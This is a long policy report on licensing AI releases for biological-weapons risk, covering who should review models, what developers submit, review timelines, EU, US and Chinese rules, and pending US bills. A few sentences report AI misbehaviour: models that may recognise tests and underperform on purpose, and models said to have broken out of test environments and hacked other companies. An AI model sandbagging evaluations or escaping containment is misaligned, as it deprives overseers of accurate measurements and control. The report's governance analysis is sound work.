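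- If AI substantially reduces the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires, screening should expand at DNA sellers, automated laboratories and makers of benchtop machines.

The events are well chosen, but at least two of the responses must be in place before the events occur. Without watermarks, officials may not know that AI designed a sequence, and without independent testing they may not learn that a novice has succeeded, so the preparatory steps in RAND's framework matter. A licensing law would make testing and tracing standing duties, and officials would use the thresholds to decide when to restrict access or refuse a release.

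Someone also has to declare that a model has crossed a threshold, and SecureBio notes that policymakers haven't decided who. For biological tools, RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, could supply part of the evidence. Their Global Risk Index produced the list of 13 tools with high potential for misuse, and RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes a follow-on project. A regularly updated index could help officials choose which tools to examine, but an index by a private institute shouldn't have legal force by itself.

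### Who should do the reviewing

The main candidates to run the licensing or review are a government body such as CAISI, private auditors that the government licenses (independent verification organizations), and a board of scientists. Each has a different weakness.

| | CAISI | Independent verification organization | Scientific board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Doesn't depend on companies, but answers to the White House | Further from politics, but depends on the companies that pay it | Could be independent of both, if the law protects its members |
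| Skill | Experience of testing AI models | Varies, but can pay private-sector salaries | Strong in biology, but would need to bring in model testers |
| Access to secrets | Easiest, as part of the government | Slower and more cumbersome | Possible for members with security clearance |
| Who pays | Taxpayers | AI developers | Taxpayers |

Sexton compares CAISI with private auditors. CAISI sits in the Commerce Department, which already runs export controls, so its authority would fit existing arrangements. But it could be slow, and it would be open to the political abuse that critics of a licence fear. Private auditors would be further from such pressure and might keep up better with the companies, but a company can choose the auditor least likely to cause trouble. A regulator could reduce this problem by assigning the auditor and collecting the fee itself.

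Bloomfield and colleagues favour an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. They want it to be neither hostile to scientists nor made up of their funders. The board would set rules for data, and would need a wider remit to judge finished models.

A government doesn't have to use the same reviewer for everything. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) proposes a flexible regulator for Britain that would oversee the development of the most advanced AI, and treats defences against the risks from biological design tools as a separate task. A single review can also be split, with CAISI or a private auditor running the tests and a board that includes biologists making the decision. That would give the testing to people with the technical skill and leave the decision to people with no fee at stake. This arrangement looks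 better than using any one of the three alone, though the handover from testers to board takes time.

CAISI can't do its share on its present budget of $15 million. Sexton proposes $100 million a year. The Institute for Progress estimates that CAISI needs at least $84 million just for the tasks that the government's AI Action Plan already gives it. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* puts the running costs of an enlarged centre at $67 million to $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million to set it up. Much of that would go on secure computers and specialist staff. The three estimates cover somewhat different work, most of it outside biology, but all are at least four times the present budget.

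### What the developer submits

The application should let reviewers check the developer's claims instead of just reading them. Five parts cover the main risks.

| Part of the file | What the developer provides | How reviewers can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Results with safeguards off, and a list of any tests dropped since the last model | Repeat some of the tests and add new ones that the developer hasn't seen |
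| Safeguard tests | Refusal rates for dangerous and for legitimate requests, and the effort it took to defeat the safeguards | Have outside experts attack the safeguards |
| Access plan | Who gets which version, and how the developer checks them | Send in test applicants with false credentials |
| Security of weights | Who can copy the weights, and how the developer would notice a theft | Send security specialists to inspect |
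| Incident plan | Who can shut the model down, how quickly, and whom they tell | Hold an unannounced drill |

SecureBio reports that companies vary in how much access they give outside evaluators, often set the scope of the testing themselves and have no duty to act on the findings. It wants standard tests, run with the same settings each time, so that scores can be compared across models. But developers can prepare for standard tests. Models may also recognise that they are being tested and do worse than they could, which Anterola and colleagues raise as a possible reason for the dip in Anthropic's results. Reviewers therefore need some private tests as well.

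The evidence submitted for review should depend on how the model will be released. For an open-weight model, refusal rates and the access plan matter little. Reviewers should test what the model can do after it has been retrained on hazardous data, and compare it with the best model anyone can already download.

Most biological tools need far less than a full file. The Frontier Model Forum focuses on tools that help to design, engineer or optimise biology or to plan experiments, and largely sets aside tools for harmless classification, interpretation or quality control. Developers of tools in the second group could register in a few minutes by answering questions about the tool's purpose and training data.

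### What the authority can decide

If officials could attach conditions to an approval, they would not have to choose between refusing a useful model and approving a risky one. They could approve a hosted version but not the release of its weights, limit some abilities to verified users, or require the developer to fix a safeguard first. Sexton recommends keeping decisions temporary, so a refusal could expire after six months unless officials renewed it with new evidence.

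Officials need a deadline for their decision, and the law has to say what happens if they miss it. Approval by default is tolerable for a hosted model, because the authority can still order changes or a shutdown. It would be a mistake for open weights, because an understaffed office could let through an irreversible release by falling behind. Developers of open-weight models should instead be able to appeal as soon as the deadline passes.

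Bloomfield and colleagues argue for deadlines and appeals by citing problems with the NIH committees that control access to human genetic data. Those committees can take months, scientists complain that some decisions look arbitrary, and appeals are difficult or impossible. Bloomfield and colleagues want appeals to go to a neutral body, and note that the Environmental Protection Agency and the US health department already offer appeals to independent tribunals. An American licence would probably need prompt decisions and access to court review to survive a free-speech challenge.

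Approval shouldn't last indefinitely. As the repeated BioTIER test showed, a safeguard that passes in May may fail in July. The authority could renew the licence yearly, rerun the safeguard tests every month or two and require a new review if the developer retrains the model or connects it to new tools. It could withdraw permission for a hosted model that no longer met the licence conditions. After an open release, it could still penalise a developer that had lied in its application.

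The authority should publish each decision, its conditions and enough of its reasoning that other developers can learn what it expects. It should withhold the test questions and any detail that would show an attacker where a model is strong or its safeguards are weak. There is little risk in also publishing totals, such as how many applications it received, approved, refused and decided late.

### How much time a review takes

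Leading AI companies now release models so often that even a short review would take up much of the time between releases. R&D World (2026) cites a tracker that put the median gap between a leading lab's releases at 49 days in the first part of 2026, down from about 170 days in 2023. A mandatory review of 30 days, the most that a June 2026 executive order asks for in its voluntary scheme, would take up about 61% of the 2026 gap, compared with 18% of the 2023 gap.

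Tiered review and early access would both reduce the delay. In a tiered review, every model gets a quick check, and only those with new or greater biological abilities get a full review. With early access, officials start testing before the developer has finished the model. The table uses invented figures for both.

| Arrangement | Delay after the model is finished | Share of the 49-day interval |
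|---|---|---|
| Full 30-day review of every model | 30 days | 61% |
| Full review of one model in four, and a 5-day check of the rest | 11 days on average | 23% |
| Full review that starts 20 days before the model is finished | 10 days | 20% |

Tiered review works only if the quick check identifies the models that need a full review, and a hurried check may miss an ability that nobody expected. With early access, officials test a version that may differ from the final one, so they would need a day or two at the end to repeat the most important tests.

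The 61% figure also overstates the burden. A company can train its next model while officials review the current one, so it could still release a model every 49 days, each 30 days later than it would have without review. That delay hurts a company most if its competitors don't face the same wait.

The authority's workload may be the tighter limit. If five companies each released a model every 49 days, officials would receive about 37 models a year and have three reviews under way at once. CAISI's entire budget of $15 million would allow about $400,000 per review, and $100 million would allow about $2.7 million. The larger amount would pay for a laboratory trial like Active Site's, but the trial would take far longer than a review. Laboratory trials therefore have to run alongside the reviews, on models already in use, and reviewers have to estimate how much better the new model is than those.

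### An imaginary tool from start to finish

Suppose a university group wants to build a tool that predicts which mutations in a respiratory virus would weaken a vaccine, to help manufacturers update vaccines sooner. Someone else could use the same predictions to look for a more dangerous virus. The deadlines below are invented.

**Classifying the data.** Before collecting any data, the lead scientist fills in a short online form. The virus infects people and the experiments measure resistance to immunity, so the form returns BDL-3. A committee at the university has 20 days to confirm the level, and does so. The group expects to use 10²² calculations for training, which is a thousandth of the EU's threshold and a tenth of the special American threshold for biological models, so a rule based on either threshold would not cover the project.

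**Training.** The group trains its tool in a shared secure computing facility because it couldn't have afforded to build its own. Congress paid for the facility, which charges users a fee, an arrangement Bloomfield and colleagues recommend. The work takes a little longer than on the university's own computers because staff check each result before it leaves the facility.

The group applies for permission to run the tool as an online service for vaccine researchers and to publish the weights with its scientific paper. In its application, the group compares the tool with the best public alternatives and reports how well an AI agent can operate it for someone with no training in the field.

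Testers from CAISI reproduce the main results and find that the tool is clearly better than anything available for download, and that an AI agent can run it for a beginner. On day 28 of a 30-day review, the board approves the online service for verified researchers for one year but forbids publication of the weights. It publishes its reasons but not the test results.

The group appeals, arguing that other scientists can't check its paper without the weights. Within another 30 days, an independent panel upholds the refusal but changes the conditions. Qualified scientists may now run the full tool inside the secure facility, and the group may publish a weaker version trained only on unrestricted data.

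Four months later, software detects that one user's account is making far more requests than usual, from an unfamiliar country. The university suspends the account that day and informs the board. Someone had stolen the user's password. The board leaves the licence in place but requires every user to have a physical security key.

**Renewal.** By the end of the year, a foreign laboratory has published an equally good tool that anyone can download. The board confirms this and drops its objection to publishing the weights, because the restriction now burdens the group without keeping the capability from anyone.

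The group has waited at most 80 days for decisions, 20 of them before the experiments began. That wait is bearable for a project of several years but might not be for a start-up. The procedure delayed open access to the ability by less than a year. Whether the delay was worthwhile depends on how many people would have misused the tool in that time and whether vaccine makers used the head start.

The weakest step is the first, which relies on the lead scientist's description of the data. If the scientist had described the data as harmless, the tool might never have reached the board. A data rule would therefore need random audits like those in the July 2026 policy on high-risk research.

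### Signs that the system is failing

If an authority never refuses an application, its reviewers may be approving applications without proper scrutiny, or applicants may be fixing problems and withdrawing weak applications before a decision. The number of conditions imposed and applications withdrawn helps to distinguish between these explanations. If there are also no conditions or withdrawals, the reviews are probably achieving little. An inspector could test the reviewers directly by submitting a fictitious application with a serious flaw.

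**Unexplained refusals.** In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model after another company told officials about a way round the model's safeguards. Sexton complains that officials later lifted the restrictions without explaining why or saying what had changed to make the model safe. Other developers couldn't learn from the episode what the government required. Some reasons have to stay secret, but an appeal panel with security clearance could read them. If similar models get different treatment and nobody outside the authority can find out why, companies will put their effort into good relations with officials.

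Any numerical limit gives developers a reason to stay just below it. They might divide one large dataset among several projects, or report two stages of training as separate models. The clearest sign of this is a cluster of projects just under the limit. The authority can respond by adding up related work from the same institution or funder, and by letting reviewers call in for review any project below the limit that seems dangerous.

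**Moving abroad.** Bloomfield and colleagues warn that scientists may shift work to countries with weaker rules, and that open data then crosses borders freely. They think the scheme can last only if every country with significant biological research adopts something similar. Officials could watch for restricted kinds of data on foreign websites, or for research groups that keep their staff at home but train and publish their models through a partner overseas. A few such cases are inevitable, but if most new tools in the restricted categories come from outside the system, the country is losing research without preventing anyone from gaining the abilities the licence is meant to restrict.

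## Government control of AI releases in law and in practice

As of December 2026, no law in the European Union, Britain or the United States requires a developer to get permission before releasing an AI model. The EU and California require the largest developers to assess biological risks and report on them. China can withhold approval from public chatbots, and does so mainly to control their political content. Even without a licensing law, American officials have blocked or delayed several releases because of concerns about hacking.

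| Rule | Models covered | Duty on biological risk | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, and others the European Commission designates | Assess the risk, reduce it and report to the AI Office | No prior approval, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| California's SB 53 | General-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Publish a safety framework, follow it and report test results | None |
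| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as California's | Much the same, with faster incident reports | None |
| China's rules on AI services | Chatbots and similar services for the public | No specific biological test | Officials can withhold approval |
| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | Models with advanced hacking abilities | None | None under the order, though officials have used export controls |

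### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. A developer whose model passes the 10²⁵ threshold must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

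The Act doesn't spell out what to test for in biology, but a code of practice published in July 2025 gives more detail. Signing the code is voluntary. It gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act, and those that don't sign have to show it some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

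The code makes signatories assess four kinds of risk, one of which is that a model helps cause a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack or accident. This includes making such weapons easier to produce and making them more harmful, so it covers experts as well as novices. For each model a signatory has to:

1. set out in a safety framework which levels of risk it recognises and what it will do at each;
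2. test the model, normally with help from independent outside evaluators;
3. decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and go ahead only if it is;
4. send the AI Office a report on the tests and the decision by the time the model is released.

The developer defines the levels, picks most of the tests and judges what is acceptable. GovAI criticises this discretion, which could allow two companies to comply while tolerating very different amounts of biological risk. A company can also skip the outside evaluators if its model is no riskier than one already assessed, or if it has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception could matter a good deal in biology, because few people can both test AI models and judge a virology protocol.

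The AI Office can demand more information, test a model itself, and order a developer to reduce a risk or take the model off the market. But it may receive the report on the day the public gets the model, which is too late if the model's weights are open.

Outsiders may not learn much from this, because the code lets companies send their frameworks to the AI Office and publish only summaries, and only where a summary would help manage the risk. Mistral could have met its duties under the code and still received its F in the Future of Life Institute's index.

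Biological AI tools mostly fall outside these duties, which apply only to general-purpose models. The Act also exempts models built solely for scientific research. Even without those limits, most of these tools would fall below the compute thresholds. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per parameter for each piece of data. Evo 2, the DNA model, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about nine trillion letters, so its training took roughly 2 × 10²⁴ calculations by that rule. That is about a fifth of the EU's threshold and a fiftieth of California's.

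### The American state laws

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on AI safety frameworks, transparency and incident reporting. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these laws. California's SB 53 came first and has been in force since January 2026. Most of its requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

The law covers catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. A model can create such a risk by giving expert-level help in making or releasing a biological weapon. An attack on the scale of the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed or sickened 22 people, would fall below the casualty threshold.

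Most usefully, SB 53 makes a company's own promises enforceable. A large developer must publish a safety framework, and the state can seek up to $1 million each time the developer violates it. But the company writes the framework itself and can weaken a biological threshold a week before a release, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Publishing a model card late, as xAI did for Grok 4, would now violate the law, because a developer must publish its report by the time it releases the model.

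The law is weaker on the theft of model weights. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the California and New York definitions of a safety incident depend on actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property. In California, a developer whose weights are stolen must report the theft as a critical incident only if somebody is hurt as a result. That makes little sense for biology, because months of laboratory work might separate the theft from the first infection. The Great American AI Act, a federal draft from June 2026, would have dropped the requirement of actual harm.

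New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California generally allows 15 days. The version the legislature first passed would also have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This ban was the part of the law closest to a licence, but the governor negotiated amendments that removed it.

California may go further. On 18 November 2026 the state released recommendations for government-set safety standards, which would reduce companies' freedom to write their own. The legislature hasn't enacted them. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* groups the recommendations with federal proposals to allow emergency shutdowns, and objects that nobody has defined what evidence would justify a shutdown.

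### China and Britain

China regulates laboratories and AI models separately, and it controls biology much more strictly in the laboratory than in AI models. Its Biosecurity Law, in force since 2021, forbids individuals from running a pathogen laboratory or experimenting on pathogens. Institutions need official approval for experiments on the most dangerous pathogens. Someone working at home with help from an AI model would therefore break Chinese law as soon as they began working with a pathogen.

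Under ethics rules from 2023, universities and companies must submit sensitive work in the life sciences, medicine and AI to an ethics committee. A short list of activities also needs a second review by outside experts, including making new species that could seriously affect human health or the environment. The only AI work on the list is developing systems that can sway public opinion and highly autonomous systems that make decisions where health or safety is at stake. The list doesn't specifically mention models that can troubleshoot virology experiments, so whether such a model gets a second review probably depends on how officials interpret the categories.

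China's registration of public AI services has become a licence in practice, as the James Madison Institute complains. But China's rules do not seem to require a company to test a model for biological weapons risk before publishing its weights worldwide. This is the largest gap for other countries, because the best open-weight models are Chinese.

Britain has no law that requires developers to get approval or submit to tests. AISI examines models by agreement with the companies.

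### How the US government came to control releases

President Trump took office in 2025 promising to free AI from government constraints, but his administration changed its mind because of hacking. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported on 5 May that the White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful models. It traced the change to a new class of models, beginning with Anthropic's Mythos, that find security flaws quickly and precisely.

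On 2 June Trump signed an executive order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". It asks developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* notes that the order expressly creates no licensing, permitting or approval requirement.

The public may wait longer than the 30 days. According to the law firm Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, the 30 days come before the developer gives the model to its trusted partners, who get it before the public does. If the partners got the model three weeks before the public, for example, the public would wait 51 days.

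The whole order is aimed at hacking. It sets up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities and a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities". Officials use the results to decide which models the order covers, as JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* explains. A model that was dangerous in biology but mediocre at hacking might therefore never qualify for review. The order involves the departments of Defense, Treasury, Homeland Security and Commerce, but not the health department, which oversees dangerous research on germs.

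The voluntary arrangement lasted ten days. On 12 June the Commerce Department issued a directive under export-control law, and Anthropic withdrew its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Export controls exist to keep sensitive technology from foreign buyers, but officials had no obvious legal tool for stopping a domestic release. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, from the Office of Rep. Lieu, calls this use of export law awkward and attributes the directive to the models' hacking abilities. Critics at the libertarian Cato Institute (2026) add that the industry could not have anticipated the directive, because the White House had not previously presented export controls as a possible penalty.

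On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations vetted by the federal government. It limited the release under pressure from the administration, according to *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) by RANE, which analyses political risk for businesses. OpenAI said that this kind of process shouldn't become "the long-term default" but that cooperating was the best way to get the models to more people. RANE thinks such limits could slow American companies and help Chinese ones sell competing models abroad.

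Anthropic's models returned on 1 July, 19 days after the directive and without any official explanation.

In early August the administration reportedly finished the framework that the June order had called for. It declined to publish the framework, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, and was still withholding it in early November. The voluntary White House Accord gives its signatories no guidance on what the government looks for when it reviews a model.

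### Why critics call it a licence

The arrangement isn't formally a licence, because a developer could release a model without showing it to anyone and not break the June order. The libertarian Cato Institute nevertheless calls it a "licensing system in disguise" and expects companies that skip the voluntary tests to face retaliation. The progressive Center for American Progress also considers the framework voluntary in name only.

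Their evidence is two episodes in one month, and only Anthropic received a formal order. No leading company has publicly refused to take part, so nobody outside the government can say how it would treat one that did. OpenAI's decision is probably the better evidence, because the company held back a model it wanted to sell, under a process it disliked, when no law required it to.

The events of June show that a government can stop a hosted model quickly. The directive worked within days, whereas a new law would have taken months or years. That speed would have been very valuable if testers had found that a model could guide a novice through making a contagious virus, but only if the model was hosted.

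In these events, permission depended on criteria that nobody had published. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) found that such case-by-case interventions had created major uncertainty. A scientist refused permission to ship anthrax bacteria can look up the rule, and a university denied a grant under the July 2026 policy on risky research can read the seven kinds of result that the policy bans, but an AI developer has nothing comparable to consult.

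The lack of an appeal may be a worse problem. The Cato Institute calls the process practically impossible to dispute and "somehow worse than a formal licensing process". A company that objects has to argue with officials who may soon be reviewing its next model. Mark and Scher think a licence would need four safeguards to survive a free-speech challenge. The June order offers at most one of them, a time limit. It sets no published standard for a refusal, provides no special route to a court and doesn't require officials to justify their decisions.

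Outsiders also can't tell whether the government's reviews test at all for help with biological weapons, because the criteria are secret. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists paper on strengthening the order, warns against accepting high-stakes AI outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". The public currently has to accept the government's reviews largely on faith too.

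Some people who want stricter control would rather keep the improvised system than have a weak law. Hashim, the editor of Transformer, makes this argument about Anthropic's draft bill, discussed below. A law that let officials act only under narrow conditions could take away the freedom they used in June.

### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). Three proposals under consideration in early December would give the government a lasting power to block dangerous models. The grid takes the FRONTIER Act's trigger and treatment of biology from the Act's July text, and most other details from *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

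| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats) and Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Trigger | More than 10²⁶ training calculations, with further duties for companies that earn and spend the most | Release of an advanced model | Use of a frontier model, inside or outside the company |
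| Reviewer | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators placed inside the companies |
| Power to block | Emergency orders | No release without approval | The Commerce Secretary can block a release, and can issue emergency orders |
| Biological risk | Named in the definition of catastrophic risk | No separate biological licence; depends on what the evaluations cover | No separate biological licence; depends on the standards the government sets |
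| Status in early December | July version in a House committee, since revised by Trahan | Introduced on 3 December | Discussion draft |

All three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call that a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from passing new laws on transparency, audits and incident reports by these developers.

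### The FRONTIER Act

The July version of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires a "frontier model" to be trained on broad data, designed for generality and adaptable to many tasks, so a specialised biological tool wouldn't count however much compute it used. The regulator could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, which protects small developers from ever-wider regulation. But if a future chatbot trained with a tenth of today's compute could help with weapons, Congress would have to change the law to cover it.

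Duties grow with the size of the developer, measured over three years.

| Developer | Size over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any size | Report on each new model by the time of release; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Also publish and follow a safety framework, hire a yearly auditor, register and pay a fee |
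| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Also hire a licensed verification organization, which reports at least every six months |

The registration resembles a licence in form, because a large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model without it. But the regulator has no general power to refuse registration, so a developer that files the right information and pays its fee can continue. Working unregistered would cost $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is a small sum for a company that has spent $1 billion on AI. Breaking the reporting rules could cost up to $1 million a day.

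The bill does license the reviewers. A verification organization would have to prove that it is independent of the AI industry, and could lose its licence if the models it approved turned out to lack adequate protection. It could keep the licence if it had found the problem and recommended a fix that the developer ignored. This gives reviewers a reason to report problems, and partly addresses the concern about auditors paid by the companies. Reviewers would send each report to the regulator and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't tone it down first. Panels of experts on particular dangers, which might include biologists, could advise on who gets a licence.

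Reviewers would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Biology panels already weigh research this way. In both cases, nobody can put a firm number on the benefits or the risk, so a company could claim that its model will lead to large medical advances.

The July text covers help with a biological weapon only if the help "is not publicly available". It also excludes risk from information that people can get in much the same form elsewhere, unless the other source is itself a general-purpose AI model. A developer couldn't excuse dangerous information by pointing out that a rival's chatbot also gives it out. The public-availability condition is more of a problem, because most of what a model tells a novice is in some published paper and a developer might claim that all of it is public. Much of the danger, though, comes from how the model picks out the right paper,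 explains it and finds the mistake in a failed experiment. A regulator could answer that no library offers such tailored advice, and would have a good case, but the bill leaves that to a court. California's phrase, "expert-level assistance", fits the evidence on uplift better.

Only the emergency power could stop a release. Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains that the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. Developers would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, which would be an improvement on Anthropic's June 2026 suspension, which had no fixed end date.

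Running all this would take staff and money. In a post on the forum LessWrong titled *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, one critic doubts that the bill provides for them.

### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

The MONITOR Act is the only one of the three that would create a full licence, requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe it as formalising what the Trump administration already does. Developers would benefit if the law set out criteria and a right of appeal, but it would disappoint anyone who hoped the June arrangement was temporary. Schiff's office announced the bill in a news release that Targeted News Service carried on 3 December, so Congress has hardly begun to examine it.

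Hashim and colleagues rate the SAFE AI Act as the strongest. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before anyone used them, including the company's own staff. This would cover internal use, which reviews at release miss. The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a model's capabilities grow. In biology, CAISI could in principle hold a model back until its safeguards matched its capabilities, without waiting for proof that the model was already dangerous.

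The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. This liability applies much more clearly to an agent that breaks into a hospital's computers than to a chatbot whose advice a terrorist follows, because in the second case the terrorist is the one who acts.

In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs argues that "no industry gets to police itself" and points to models that broke out of test environments and hacked other companies. The announcement does not mention biological weapons. The sponsors and the White House both emphasize hacking, and the risk is that the resulting standards will cover it in detail but cover biology only thinly. Beyer said in November that the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text, so biologists have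 time to ask for more coverage of biology.

The draft's worst feature is its timetable, under which the emergency power would start almost at once but most of the other measures would wait 18 months. At one model every 49 days, each leading company would release about 11 in that time.

None of the three seems likely to cover the specialised biological tools that worry researchers most. The DNA screening bill from Cotton and Klobuchar would address biology more directly, but it puts no duties on AI developers.

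### How imminent a biological risk has to be

Several proposals let officials act only against an imminent risk. That standard suits hacking, where a model can find a flaw and exploit it the same day. A biological attack with a model's help would take months of laboratory work, and at the time of release nobody would know who might attempt it. A company could fairly argue that no particular attack was imminent, even if its model had doubled novices' success in a laboratory trial. The July version of the FRONTIER Act defines imminent as "present or impending", which gives officials a little more freedom to act. A better test for biology would be whether the danger would become irreversible if officials waited, which would let them stop a release of open weights on weaker evidence.

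Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises Politico's reporting on a draft bill that Anthropic has circulated in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would have 72 hours after completing an assessment to report such a risk. Developers could pay the evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results. The bill would also override some state laws.

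Anthropic calls these policies sensible and says it has promoted them openly since June. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. The criticism seems right for biology. The draft names biological weapons, but an official who had to prove imminence could rarely use the power before release. Anthropic has an interest in clear limits because two of its models were withdrawn without any. But published criteria and an appeal could equally provide those limits without such a demanding standard of proof.

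### Other bills and the prospects for a vote

Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a licensing framework in 2023 and have since moved to a milder bill. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would set up a federal testing programme in the Energy Department and require developers to take part before releasing an advanced model. Its stated purpose is to give Congress data for later rules. Such data would be useful in biology, where there are currently few trials.

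The AI Kill Switch Act, from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to be able to shut their systems down. Senator John Kennedy planned his own kill-switch bill in September, and Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A kill switch would help if a hosted model were giving dangerous advice, but not if the model's weights were open, because the developer can't shut down copies that other people have downloaded.

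Congress has been slow to vote on AI bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by 17 September. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that senators described similar delays that week for the Kennedy, Sanders and Hawley bills. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the July version as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. That version had two Democratic and three Republican sponsors, including Jay Obernolte, who introduced it. Obernolte has not formally backed Trahan's revision, so the SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor.

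Like the DNA screening bills, all of these will lapse if they don't pass by early January. Democrats take control of Congress that month, but a bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto. If the SAFE AI Act became law in July 2027, most of it would take effect in January 2029, the month the next president takes office.
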